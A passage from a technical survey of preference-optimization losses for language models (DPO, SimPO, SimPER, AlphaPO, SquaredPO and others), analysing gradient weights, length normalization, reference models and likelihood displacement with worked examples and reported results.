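The weight on the preference term, λ, had an effect at least as large. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with three values of λ. At 0.1, the rejected outputs' log-probabilities stayed about the same, and the loss improved because the chosen outputs became more likely. At 0.5, the chosen outputs' log-probabilities rose and the rejected outputs' fell. At 1.0, both fell while the gap between them widened. The published Mistral models use λ = 0.1. The model trained at 1.0 did worse on extraction, math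 and reasoning questions than the one trained at 0.1, but better on roleplay and the humanities.

### Length normalization and long rejected outputs

SimPO also normalizes by length but keeps the logarithm. Without normalization, length alone can dominate the margin. The earlier pair, with a 200-token chosen output and a 100-token rejected one, had a margin of −10.5. With the labels swapped, the margin is 10.5 and the logistic weight is about 0.00003. The gradient then comes almost entirely from pairs whose chosen output is longer.

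Meng and colleagues found the pattern this arithmetic predicts. They trained a version of SimPO without length normalization and measured its margins with the usual per-token score. The margins were negative for pairs whose chosen output was shorter than the rejected one, and the model's scores rose strongly with length. With normalization, the margins were positive regardless of the difference in length. Removing normalization hurt results more than removing any other single design choice they tested.

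Losses that use a ratio to a reference model avoid this initial imbalance because every margin starts at zero, but normalization helped there too. *RainbowPO* added it to DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the result on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers. The win rate, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 41.9% to 44.3%, and the answers became about a tenth shorter.

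Normalization has two opposite effects on a long rejected output. Each token gets a weaker push, because the contrast weight is β/n. If the first five tokens of a harmful 500-token answer commit the model to writing the rest, each of those five gets a tenth of the push it would get in a 50-token answer. But the same drop in average log-probability reduces the probability of the complete text much more. A drop of 0.1 makes a 50-token text about 150 times less likely, and a 500-token text about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely. This second effect has little practical value, because the model would almost never have written exactly those 500 tokens again.

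If two outputs share an opening, their gradients on the shared tokens cancel when the loss uses plain log-probabilities. SimPO's length normalization leaves a remainder of β(1/n_w − 1/n_l), where n_w and n_l are the lengths of the preferred and rejected outputs. When a 200-token answer is preferred to a 50-token one, this remainder is negative, so training lowers the probability of the shared opening.

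### Raw probability in SimPER

Some methods go further and replace the logarithm. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, use the loss

−q(w) + q(l)

which has no β, no target margin and no reference model. The link weight is 1 for every pair, and the contrast weight is q/n. If the chosen output has q = 0.6 and the rejected one has q = 0.05, the chosen one gets 12 times the push at equal length.

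The gradient of log p equals ∇p/p, and it stays bounded as an output's probability p goes to zero because ∇p shrinks in proportion to p. For a single token, the entry of ∇p for the token's own logit is p(1 − p), and dividing by p leaves 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. Xiao and colleagues overlook this when they argue that DPO and SimPO push too hard on rejected outputs. They conclude that the push on the rejected output, relative to the push on the chosen one, becomes infinite as the rejected output's probability goes to zero. They are still right that SimPER is gentler on rejected outputs, but the reason is that SimPER's push fades as those outputs become rare.

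SimPER can quickly lower the probability of a bad output that the model writes often, but it has very little effect on one that is already rare. For single-token outputs with the same step size and link weight, halving a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.0005 takes about 1,400 times as many steps with raw probability as with log-probability.

This did no visible harm on ordinary measures of answer quality. Xiao and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and SimPER beat SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.9 to 5.7 percentage points in all four cases. Chosen outputs also lost less probability during training than under SimPO at any of the settings tested. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this helps with math, where the chosen answer is usually the correct one. The Llama base model scored 51.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school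 math problems, when trained with SimPER and 31.5% when trained with SimPO.

In their test of safety alignment, Pythia-2.8B trained with SimPER on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data won about 60% of comparisons with the dataset's chosen answers, more than when trained with SimPO, DPO or IPO. GPT-4 judged overall quality, so this win rate again doesn't measure how often the model still produces harmful answers.

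### A family from raw to inverse probability

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, place the logarithm and raw probability in one family of contrast functions:

s = β(1 − q^(−α))/α

As α approaches zero, the score becomes β log q, as in SimPO. It is linear in the probability q at α = −1 and linear in 1/q at α = 1. The contrast weight is (β/n) × q^(−α), so a positive α gives more weight to the rarer output and a negative α gives more weight to the more common one.

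AlphaPO keeps the logistic link, but α also changes the margin. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of one-token outputs, where the chosen output has a log-probability of −1 and the rejected output has −2. The table uses that pair with β = 1 and no target margin. The last two columns show each contrast weight multiplied by the link weight.

| α | Contrast weight, chosen | Contrast weight, rejected | Link weight | Push on chosen | Push on rejected |
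|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 0.009 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 54.6 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

A larger α gives the rare rejected output more contrast weight, but it also increases the margin, which makes the link weight fall sharply. The gradient on the rejected output is strongest at a small positive α. Gupta and colleagues prove that for correctly ordered pairs, the gradient vanishes as α approaches positive or negative infinity. For misordered pairs, where the chosen output is the rarer one, the gradient grows without limit as α increases, and most of the increase goes to raising the chosen output's probability.

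This family of contrast functions depends on length normalization. If a 100-token output has probability 0.5 at every token, its length-normalized probability q is 0.5, and q^(−0.25) is about 1.2. The same power of the whole-output probability is about 34 million. Gupta and colleagues note that an earlier method, f-DPO, used related functions without length normalization and performed best with the ordinary logarithm.

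The best α was 0.25 for training the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and 0.1 for Gemma-2-9B. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from SimPO's 29.7% to 33.0% for Mistral and from 42.1% to 45.4% for Llama. For Gemma it rose by only 0.4 points, and the unadjusted win rate fell. Part of the gain may come from other settings, because the best Mistral run also used a higher learning rate than SimPO's, and the best Llama run used a larger target margin.

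Gupta and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smaller fall in the probabilities of both outputs. Their sweep of α from −2 to 2 only partly supports this, because the probabilities fell most for values of α near zero and least at the extremes.

The two sets of experiments also give no consistent answer on whether rare outputs should get more or less of the gradient than the logarithm gives them. AlphaPO's scores dropped faster below the best α than above it, and raw probability (α = −1) is on the lower side, yet SimPER used raw probability and beat SimPO. SimPER differs from AlphaPO at α = −1 in having a constant link weight and no target margin, and neither paper tests the other's loss.

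### Common and rare tokens inside one output

The tokens within an output don't share its gradient equally, no matter how the loss divides the gradient between the two outputs. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) measures the gradient of a token's log-probability by summing the absolute values of its entries for all logits. For a token with probability p, its own logit contributes 1 − p and the other logits together contribute another 1 − p, for a total of 2(1 − p). If a 100-token rejected output has 95 tokens at probability 0.99 and five at 0.1, the five rare tokens receive 83% of the total gradient on the logits.

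Those five tokens may be where the answer goes wrong, or they may just be unusual wording. In a rejected math solution, for instance, most of the arithmetic can be correct, and DPO lowers the probability of the correct steps along with the error.

GAW-PO reduces the penalty on rejected tokens that resemble what the chosen outputs teach. Before training, Dutulescu and colleagues compute a gradient for each chosen output, dividing each token's contribution by 2(1 − p) so that a few surprising tokens don't dominate. That division turns the gradient of a token's log-probability into half the gradient of its log odds, so it applies the even slope of log odds token by token, which ORPO's averaged q does not. They then take the dot product of each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of its paired chosen output and with the average over all chosen outputs, and keep the larger value, s_t.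 The token's weight in the DPO loss is

σ(−s_t / largest |s| in the same output)

which lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A rejected token whose gradient points the same way as the chosen outputs' gets a low weight. In one example, the prompt asked for a bare list of drug combinations and the rejected answer wrapped the list in a code block. The marker that opened the code block got a high weight, and the correctly copied drug names got low ones.

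Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks of math, reasoning, coding and question answering. With β = 0.1, GAW-PO scored 42.0 and DPO 41.0, but GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's. A second experiment used the same learning rate for both and gradually lowered β from 0.2 to 0.002, which lets the model move further from the reference model. DPO scored highest at a β of about 0.02, and its score collapsed at lower values. GAW-PO kept improving and reached 47.8 at the lowest value.

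Much of that stability came from penalizing the rejected output less. When every rejected token got the same weight of 0.489, the average of GAW-PO's weights, the model still scored 45.7 at β = 0.002. Random weights between 0 and 1 gave 44.5. Choosing which tokens to penalize mattered most for code. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, GAW-PO scored 75.4, equal weights 62.4 and random weights 53.9.

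## What changes when probabilities are measured against a reference model?

DPO and IPO score an output by how far its probability has moved since training began, while ORPO, SimPO and SimPER score it by how likely the model is to write it. DPO's score is β log t, where t is the ratio p(y)/p_ref(y). Before the first step, t equals 1 for every output, however likely the output is, so every pair starts with a margin of zero and the same link weight. A reference-free logistic loss starts with unequal weights, close to 1 for pairs that the model orders badly and close to 0 for pairs that it already orders well.

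### A pair that starts 100 to 1 in the wrong order

Suppose the rejected output is 100 times as likely as the chosen one, a gap of 4.6 in log-probability. The table shows the link weight at three points as training closes that gap, with β = 1. The squared loss is the IPO loss, scaled so that its target is a gain of 2.

| Loss | Start: rejected 100 times as likely | Rejected 10 times as likely | Equally likely |
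|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Reference-free logistic | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Squared, with reference | 4.0 | −0.6 | −5.2 |

DPO measures its margin relative to the reference model, so the margin has already reached 4.6 when the gap closes and the two outputs are equally likely. Its weight is then only 0.01, even though the model doesn't yet favor the chosen output. The reference-free loss still has half its maximum weight at that point. The squared loss stops earliest, reaching its target margin while the rejected output is still about 13 times as likely as the chosen one. If training on other pairs pushes the margin past that target, the squared loss brings it back down.

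If each output has its own logit, as in the five-output example, each small step widens the margin by 2ησ(−m). Summing these steps shows that DPO needs about 18 times as many steps as the reference-free loss to make the two outputs equally likely.

A smaller β weakens the effect. At β = 0.1, DPO's weight on this pair is still 0.39 when the order flips. But whole outputs often differ by far more than 4.6. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a standard deviation of 46.7 in the gap between chosen and rejected outputs under Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At β = 0.1, a pair with a gap of −46 goes through the same weights as the DPO row in the table.

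Much of that spread probably comes from length, so a pair can count as misordered just because its chosen output is longer.

### How seldom DPO reverses an order

In 2024, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reported that DPO rarely corrects misordered pairs. The experiments trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and tracked the order of 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run described in most detail, DPO had reversed fewer than 10% of the misordered pairs when the validation loss reached its minimum. The training loss still fell, mostly because margins grew on pairs already in the right order.

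If the reference model's gap is −c, the order becomes correct only once the pair's loss falls to −log σ(βc) or below. For the 100-to-1 pair at β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69 and has to fall to 0.01, so nearly 99% of the possible reduction comes before the order flips.

The endpoint of training looks much better. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen output, fully minimizing the loss gives

p(w)/p(l) = p_ref(w)/p_ref(l) × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

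At β = 1, the 100-to-1 pair ends in the right order only if more than 99% of raters prefer w. At β = 0.1, a little over 61% is enough. The same paper applied this formula to four released chat models, using a dataset with several raters per pair. For a moderate β, the formula predicted that the models would order 93% to 99% of pairs correctly, but they ordered 40% to 42% correctly. Comparing average log-probabilities per token raised the actual figure to 53% or 54%, so length accounts for part of the shortfall but not most of it.

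### Does DPO still match RLHF on misordered pairs?

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO solves the same problem as RLHF only under a condition on the reference model. At the RLHF optimum, the log-probability gap between w and l is

reference gap + (r(w) − r(l))/β

If the reference gap is negative enough, this sum is negative too, and the optimal model still favors the rejected output. They conclude that the two methods are equivalent only if the sum is positive for every pair in the data. Where it isn't, they say RLHF settles on a compromise, while DPO keeps pushing the model toward the chosen output with a shrinking weight. A model can then enter what they call the undesirable solution space, where it favors the rejected output less than the reference does but still favors it. The DPO loss improves throughout this region, but the weight shrinks as the model gets closer to ranking the pair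 correctly.

Their account of the fading weight is sound, and the 100-to-1 pair is an example of it, but their claim about equivalence is weaker. When the labels occur in their true proportions, DPO's expected loss is minimized exactly at the RLHF optimum, whatever the sign of the gap. Unanimous labels cause the endless push toward the chosen output, and they make DPO differ from RLHF on correctly ordered pairs too. The condition instead tests whether the optimum shared by both methods ranks the chosen output first.

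Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs failed the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This is close to the share of pairs that the reference model misorders, because the reward term averaged 0.20, which is very small compared with the spread of 46.7. An average of 0.20 implies a reward difference of 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry model means raters choose w about 50.5% of the time. Fewer pairs would fail if the rewards were scaled to reflect stronger preferences.

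They also deliberately weakened the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, which raised the share of failing pairs to between 53% and 60%. Starting from these weakened models, they then trained on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were between 15% and 17%, while their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO, unrelated to contrastive preference optimization), scored between 24% and 28%. DPO left many pairs just short of the correct order, and the new loss put most of them in the correct order. With the ordinary starting model, the new method's advantage was much smaller, 26.6% against 25.1%.

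The new loss subtracts γ(1/p_ref(w) + 1/p_ref(l)) from DPO's margin, so a pair needs a larger gain before its link weight falls. Applied literally to whole outputs, the formula subtracts too much. For a 100-token text with probability 0.9 at every token, 1/p_ref is about 38,000, which would keep the link weight near 1 for every such pair.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler repair called HyPO, which replaces the reference gap with zero whenever it is negative. The 100-to-1 pair then gets the weights in the table's reference-free row. A pair that the reference orders correctly by 100 to 1 starts with a weight of 0.50, as in DPO, whereas a reference-free loss would give it 0.01.

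Yuan and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model with both losses under identical settings. HyPO ordered 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly and DPO 55.9%, and HyPO's answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's. Choosing a better reference model would not have removed the problem, since even a model already trained with SimPO misordered about 45% of the pairs. They acknowledge that when the label is wrong and the reference is right, HyPO pushes the model harder toward the wrong answer than DPO does.

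### The case for keeping the reference

The fading weight leaves some pairs in the wrong order, but it also limits how far training moves the model. If the rejected text is 100 times as likely as the preferred one, reversing their order takes a large change in the parameters, which could also change the probabilities of other texts.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports that early in DPO training, Pythia-2.8B ordered more pairs correctly and also won more comparisons judged by GPT-4. Once its parameters had moved far enough from their starting values, the win rate fell, although ordering and test loss kept improving. In a second experiment, the researchers multiplied the reference term by factors from 0 to 2. Ordering and win rate moved together when the reference had more influence. The researchers suspect that pushing margins too far damages writing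 abilities acquired in pretraining. Their results also suggest that correct ordering is a poor goal in itself, since a model may rarely write either text in a pair.

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the chosen outputs come from the reference model and the rejected ones from a worse model, and that the target model differs from the reference in the same direction as the reference differs from the worse model. The pairs then describe a change to make to the reference rather than the final probabilities. Under these assumptions, the paper proves that preference training recovers the target only if the score is β log t plus a constant. In a synthetic test built to satisfy the assumptions, DPO came closer to the target than SLiC, ORPO or SimPO. Whether the result applies to real training depends on how closely real pairs fit the assumptions.

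The reference also protects less of the model's behavior than you would expect from the RLHF objective, which penalizes drift over everything the model might write. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) derives the same DPO loss from a penalty that covers only the outputs in the dataset. Nothing in the loss directly constrains the rest of the model's behavior, so smaller updates protect its other abilities only indirectly.

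### Contrasts from other divergences

DPO's log t comes from the KL penalty, and other penalties lead to other contrast functions. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, worked this out for the f-divergences, which have the form

sum over all outputs y of p_ref(y) × g(t), with g(1) = 0

(The literature writes f for g, but f already stands for the link function here.) Choosing g(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. Maximizing the average reward minus β times this penalty, with probabilities that sum to one, gives

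r(y) = β g′(t) + λ

The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the same for every output, so it cancels from the margin, as Z did for DPO. The contrast function is therefore β g′(t), and Wang and colleagues call the resulting family of losses f-DPO.

The derivation fails if the optimum gives some output a probability of zero. The constraint that probabilities can't be negative then adds a term that differs between outputs and doesn't cancel. Wang and colleagues rule this out by excluding penalties whose slope g′ is finite at zero. This excludes the plain chi-squared divergence, g(t) = (t − 1)², whose slope at zero is −2.

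The contrast weight is the slope of the contrast function with respect to log p, which here equals β t g″(t). The table gives this weight for β = 1 and includes two later losses.

| Penalty | Contrast function | Contrast weight | t = 0.01 | t = 1 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (DPO) | log t | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL | −1/t | 1/t | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2t/(1 + t)) | 1/(1 + t) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
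| Chi-squared plus KL (χPO) | t + log t | 1 + t | 1.01 | 2 | 11 |
| SquaredPO | (log t)/t | (1 − log t)/t | 561 | 1 | −0.13 |

All these weights depend only on t, so common and rare outputs again start with equal weights, which differ only as the outputs' probabilities move away from the reference model's. Forward KL, for example, pushes hardest on outputs that have already lost probability. Wang and colleagues found that choosing a divergence involves a tradeoff between reward and the variety of the model's answers.

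Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, proposed χPO (chi-squared preference optimization) because they considered the KL penalty too weak against outputs that the data barely cover. A reward learned from a limited set of pairs may be wrong for such outputs, and training can then make a bad one common. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL optimum can multiply an output's probability by as much as e^(R/β), while the limit for χPO is about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 for KL and 11 for χPO. Both penalties let an output's probability fall by a factor of about e^(R/β), so χPO tightens only the limit on increases. χPO adds a KL term to the chi-squared penalty only to make the slope infinite at zero probability, and any positive weight on that term gives the same guarantees.

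A four-output example from Huang and colleagues illustrates the difference. In one version, the reference model writes a decent output half the time, a poor one 40% of the time, and two rare ones 5% of the time each. The decent output has a reward of 0.5, one rare output has a reward of 1, and the other two outputs have a reward of 0. With ten comparisons sampled from the reference, there is a 12% chance that neither rare output appears, in which case nothing in the data distinguishes them. If training then favors the wrong one, the KL optimum at β = 0.1 gives the bad rare output a probability of 0.94 and the decent one 0.06. χPO gives them 0.26 and 0.72. Under DPO, every output in the data loses probability, including the decent one, which makes this a case of likelihood displacement. This result depends on a model class so restricted that it must favor one of the two rare outputs.

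### SquaredPO

Pipano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would prevent this loss of probability. One of their two conditions is that g′(t) must go to minus infinity as t goes to zero, which keeps every output's probability positive. They show that convexity, which Wang and colleagues had required, is unnecessary.

The second condition is that g must have its minimum at t = 1 or above. This follows from their finding that penalizing only the dataset's outputs leads to the same loss. Suppose that, under this restricted penalty, g has its minimum at some c no greater than 1, and some output outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it. Then at every optimum, each output in the dataset, whether chosen or rejected, has at most c times its original probability. The value of c is 1/e (about 0.37) for t log t and about 0.57 for χPO.

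The function g(t) = (log t)²/2 has its minimum at t = 1. Its derivative, the contrast function (log t)/t, goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero, so both conditions hold. The loss looks like DPO with β replaced by β/t for each output. If the chosen output falls to a tenth of its original probability, its effective β becomes ten times as large.

The derivative of (log t)/t is (1 − log t)/t², so the score peaks at t = e, about 2.7, and then declines. An output whose probability has doubled gets the same score as one whose probability has quadrupled. Once a chosen output passes the peak, the loss pushes its probability back down. The chosen output can never add more than β/e to the margin, so most of the improvement has to come from lowering the rejected output's probability.

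SquaredPO stops pushing down the rejected output when its wording has become only slightly less likely at each token. At β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, if the rejected output has fallen to 1/400 of its original probability and the chosen output's probability hasn't changed, SquaredPO's margin is about 24 and its link weight is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. DPO's link weight is still 0.49. For a 100-token text, this 400-fold fall is only about 6% per token.

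Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with preferred and dispreferred summaries. They used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with the starting model's. The table gives the win rates in percent.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
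| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

Unlike SquaredPO, DPO got much worse with longer training. But SquaredPO barely improved on the starting model, and DPO trained for one pass had the best score in the table. On AlpacaEval 2, the models trained for one pass had nearly equal length-controlled win rates: 29.2% for SquaredPO, 29.3% for χPO and 29.6% for DPO.

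The methods differed more clearly in the chosen outputs' probabilities, which fell under both SquaredPO and DPO, but less under SquaredPO and without DPO's most extreme drops. Of the chosen outputs that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

Pipano and colleagues describe their second condition as proved necessary, but not proved sufficient, for avoiding displacement. It can't be sufficient, because DPO also satisfies it when the KL penalty is written differently. Subtracting t − 1 from t log t doesn't change the full KL divergence, since both models' probabilities sum to one. The new g has its minimum at t = 1, and its slope is log t, which gives exactly the DPO loss. SquaredPO's milder drops more likely come from the steepness of (log t)/t below t = 1, which pushes a falling chosen output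 back up and soon stops the rejected one from being pushed down.

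## Where does the probability taken from a rejected output go?

With SquaredPO, the probabilities of chosen outputs still fall, but more slowly. When a chosen and a rejected output both become less likely, the probability they lose goes to other outputs. Depending on which outputs gain it, suppressing an unwanted answer can lead the model to give a better answer, a variant of the unwanted one, or something worse.

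### Pushing one output down

Take the five-output example and leave out the chosen term for now, so that training only lowers log p(B). A step of size η against its gradient changes the logits by

−η(1 − p(B)) for B, and +η p(k) for each other output k

The logit of every output except B, the rejected one, rises in proportion to that output's current probability. With η = 2, C's logit rises by 1.20, A's by 0.60, D's by 0.10 and E's by 0.06. After the softmax, C's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.76, while A's falls from 0.30 to 0.21, D's from 0.05 to 0.02, E's from 0.03 to 0.01 and B's from 0.02 to 0.001. B loses only 0.019, but C gains 0.158, mostly from A.

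Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove that such a push always lowers B and always raises the most likely of the other outputs. For a small step, a short formula covers the rest. Let S be the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent samples from the model are the same output. Then log p(k) changes by

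η × ( p(k) + p(B) − S )

so output k gains only if p(k) + p(B) is larger than S. In the example S is 0.45. C passes with 0.62, and A fails with 0.32. S is high when a few outputs hold most of the probability, so a peaked distribution has few winners. A likely B makes it easier for every other output to gain. If B and C swap probabilities, so that B starts at 0.60 and C at 0.02, the same push takes B down to 0.29 and raises all four of the others, with A going from 0.30 to 0.59.

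*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis, gives an intuition for where the probability goes. The probability of a rejected output B is a fraction whose denominator is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so it shrinks if that sum grows. Because the exponential gets steeper as its input increases, raising the largest logit by a given amount adds the most to the denominator.

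Ren and Sutherland also ran the calculation on a small classifier with 50 classes. When all classes had a probability of about 0.02, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the others. When a handful of classes held most of the probability, pushing down the most likely class moved its probability to the other likely ones. In the same distribution, pushing down a class with a probability of about 0.00001 raised the most likely class sharply and lowered all the others, including the other likely ones. This last case resembles training on off-policy pairs, where the model would rarely write the rejected text.

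### Adding the chosen output

A preference loss also raises the probability of the preferred output, A. If the two contrast weights are equal, as in DPO, the −p(k) terms of the two gradients cancel. This leaves a push of +1 on A's logit, −1 on the logit of the rejected output, B, and 0 on all the others. The change in log p(A) is then proportional to 1 − p(A) + p(B), which is never negative, so p(A) cannot fall.

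With unequal weights, the cancellation is incomplete. If A has weight a and B has weight b, the logit of any third output k changes by

η × (b − a) × p(k)

This leftover has the largest effect on likely outputs other than A and B. It raises them when B has the larger weight, which is a weaker version of squeezing, and lowers them when A has the larger weight.

The table shows the probabilities of the five outputs after one step under different contrast functions. In each column, B's weight times the step size is about 2.

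| Output | Start | B down only | Log-probability | Log odds | Inverse probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| B (rejected) | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| E | 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

The rejected output, B, ends up with nearly the same probability under each loss, but whether A or C ends up more probable depends on the loss. Someone who tracked only B would therefore see almost no difference between these losses.

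Log odds give A a weight of 1/0.70, or 1.43, and B a weight of 1/0.98, or 1.02. The leftover is −0.41 × p(k), which lowers C the most. Inverse probability gives B fifteen times A's weight, so A falls even though the loss contains a term that raises it. In this example, A falls whenever B's weight is more than 6.4 times A's. AlphaPO's weights reach that ratio at an α of about 0.7, well above the values that worked best for real models. Log odds can never make A fall here, because B's weight would have to be more than twice A's. That happens only when B holds over half the probability, and in that case pushing B down raises every other output.

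The same arithmetic applies to next-token probabilities at the point where two real outputs first differ. Under SimPO's length normalization, each token in a 50-token rejected answer has eight times the weight of a token in a 400-token chosen one. With the probabilities in the table, this difference lowers the probability of the chosen answer's first distinct token.

An SFT term adds −ηλp(k) to the logit of every output except A, which works directly against squeezing.

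### Contexts that only the rejected output reaches

The cancellation requires the chosen and rejected tokens to compete in the same softmax. Suppose the chosen answer to a question about Australia's capital is "Canberra, which lies inland" and the rejected one is "Sydney, which lies on the coast". The two city names compete in the same softmax. But the model predicts the words after "Sydney" in a context that the chosen answer never reaches, so training only lowers the probabilities of the rejected words there. If the rejected answer continues with an unusual word, lowering that word's probability raises the probability of the continuation that was already most likely.

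On its own, this changes only what the model would write after "Sydney". It affects other texts through shared parameters. According to a formula in Ren's thesis, the effect on another context depends on how strong the squeezing is where it occurs and how similar the network's gradients are in the two contexts. Ren and Sutherland accept that the chosen term cancels squeezing when the contexts are identical, but argue that squeezing still dominates when they are dissimilar. They leave the interaction between the two pushes to later work.

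### The search for the missing probability

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and in two small Qwen1.5 models. They trained on 5,000 examples from Anthropic's dataset and, separately, on 5,000 from UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probability of the chosen and rejected answers, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, chosen answers to other prompts, unrelated English sentences and scrambled words.

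Under DPO, all of these texts eventually lost probability. The rejected answer fell fastest, followed by its rephrasings, then rephrasings of the chosen answer, and finally the chosen answer itself. So training against a rejected answer also makes other wordings of it less likely, but in these runs good answers lost probability too.

To find out which tokens had gained probability, they recorded the log-probability of the model's top-ranked next token at every position in each chosen answer. The sum over positions rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO. For comparison, the log-probability of the chosen answers had risen from −130 to −90 during supervised fine-tuning.

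The sum measures how peaked the model's predictions have become. It is not the log-probability of a text the model would write, because each prediction follows the words of the chosen answer rather than the model's own earlier output. Squeezing should raise the sum, but so would anything else that made the model more confident.

Two further results make squeezing a more likely cause. When the models had more supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which makes their predictions more peaked, the tracked texts lost probability faster. Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned a Qwen1.5-1.8B model on both the chosen and the rejected answers before running DPO, so that the rejected answers would no longer be rare. With this change, the other texts lost probability more slowly and the top-token sum ended lower.

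That model's answers also improved. Before DPO, it won 47% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned only on chosen answers. After both models had four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. Including the rejected answers doubled the number of answers used in fine-tuning, which may have helped in other ways. The method is better suited to ordinary preference data, where the rejected answer is often decent, than to safety training, where it would first teach the model to write the harmful text.

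### When the chosen output loses probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call the displacement benign if the outputs that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if those outputs are much worse.

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't fully explain displacement. Ren and Sutherland derived squeezing in a linear model, where the network's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed and only the output layer learns. Razin and colleagues prove that for a single pair of one-token outputs in that model, the chosen output never loses probability, because of the cancellation described above. If displacement also happens in real networks with one prompt and one-token answers, something other than squeezing must cause it.

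They tested this with prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model would say it. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on suitable one-word answers, they ran DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, with one token as the chosen output and another as the rejected one. They repeated each case with up to ten prompts and kept the runs in which the loss fell steadily. The table lists the largest average fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, and the tokens whose probability had risen the most by the end of training.

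| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall | Main gains over all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "yes" +0.73, Yes +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of "no" +0.84 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes +0.71, variants of "yes" +0.22 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | No +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" +0.97 |
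| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure +0.86 |

The variants are the same word with a leading space or different capitalization, which the model treats as separate tokens. In every case, the chosen token's probability fell by at least 0.21 at some point, so displacement doesn't require long outputs or many training pairs.

When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer No to Never, the probability of Yes rose by 0.40 on average in the first five steps, and Yes was among the top gainers in all eight runs. By step 25, however, most of the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space. In the two Gemma cases, and when Llama was trained to prefer Sure, the chosen token ended well above its starting probability, so its reported fall was temporary. These experiments show that preference training can raise the probability of an answer with the opposite meaning, at least temporarily. They don't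 show that the increase lasts, though a run that stopped early could keep it.

Models without the initial fine-tuning and models trained with IPO showed the same kind of fall. Under IPO, OLMo-1B's probability for No fell from 0.88 to 0.01 while Yes and Sure rose. Most of the other falls under IPO were small, between 0.01 and 0.25. Razin and colleagues had to use a learning rate ten times lower for IPO to keep training stable, so the smaller falls may be due to the learning rate rather than the squared link.

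### A direction from Never to No

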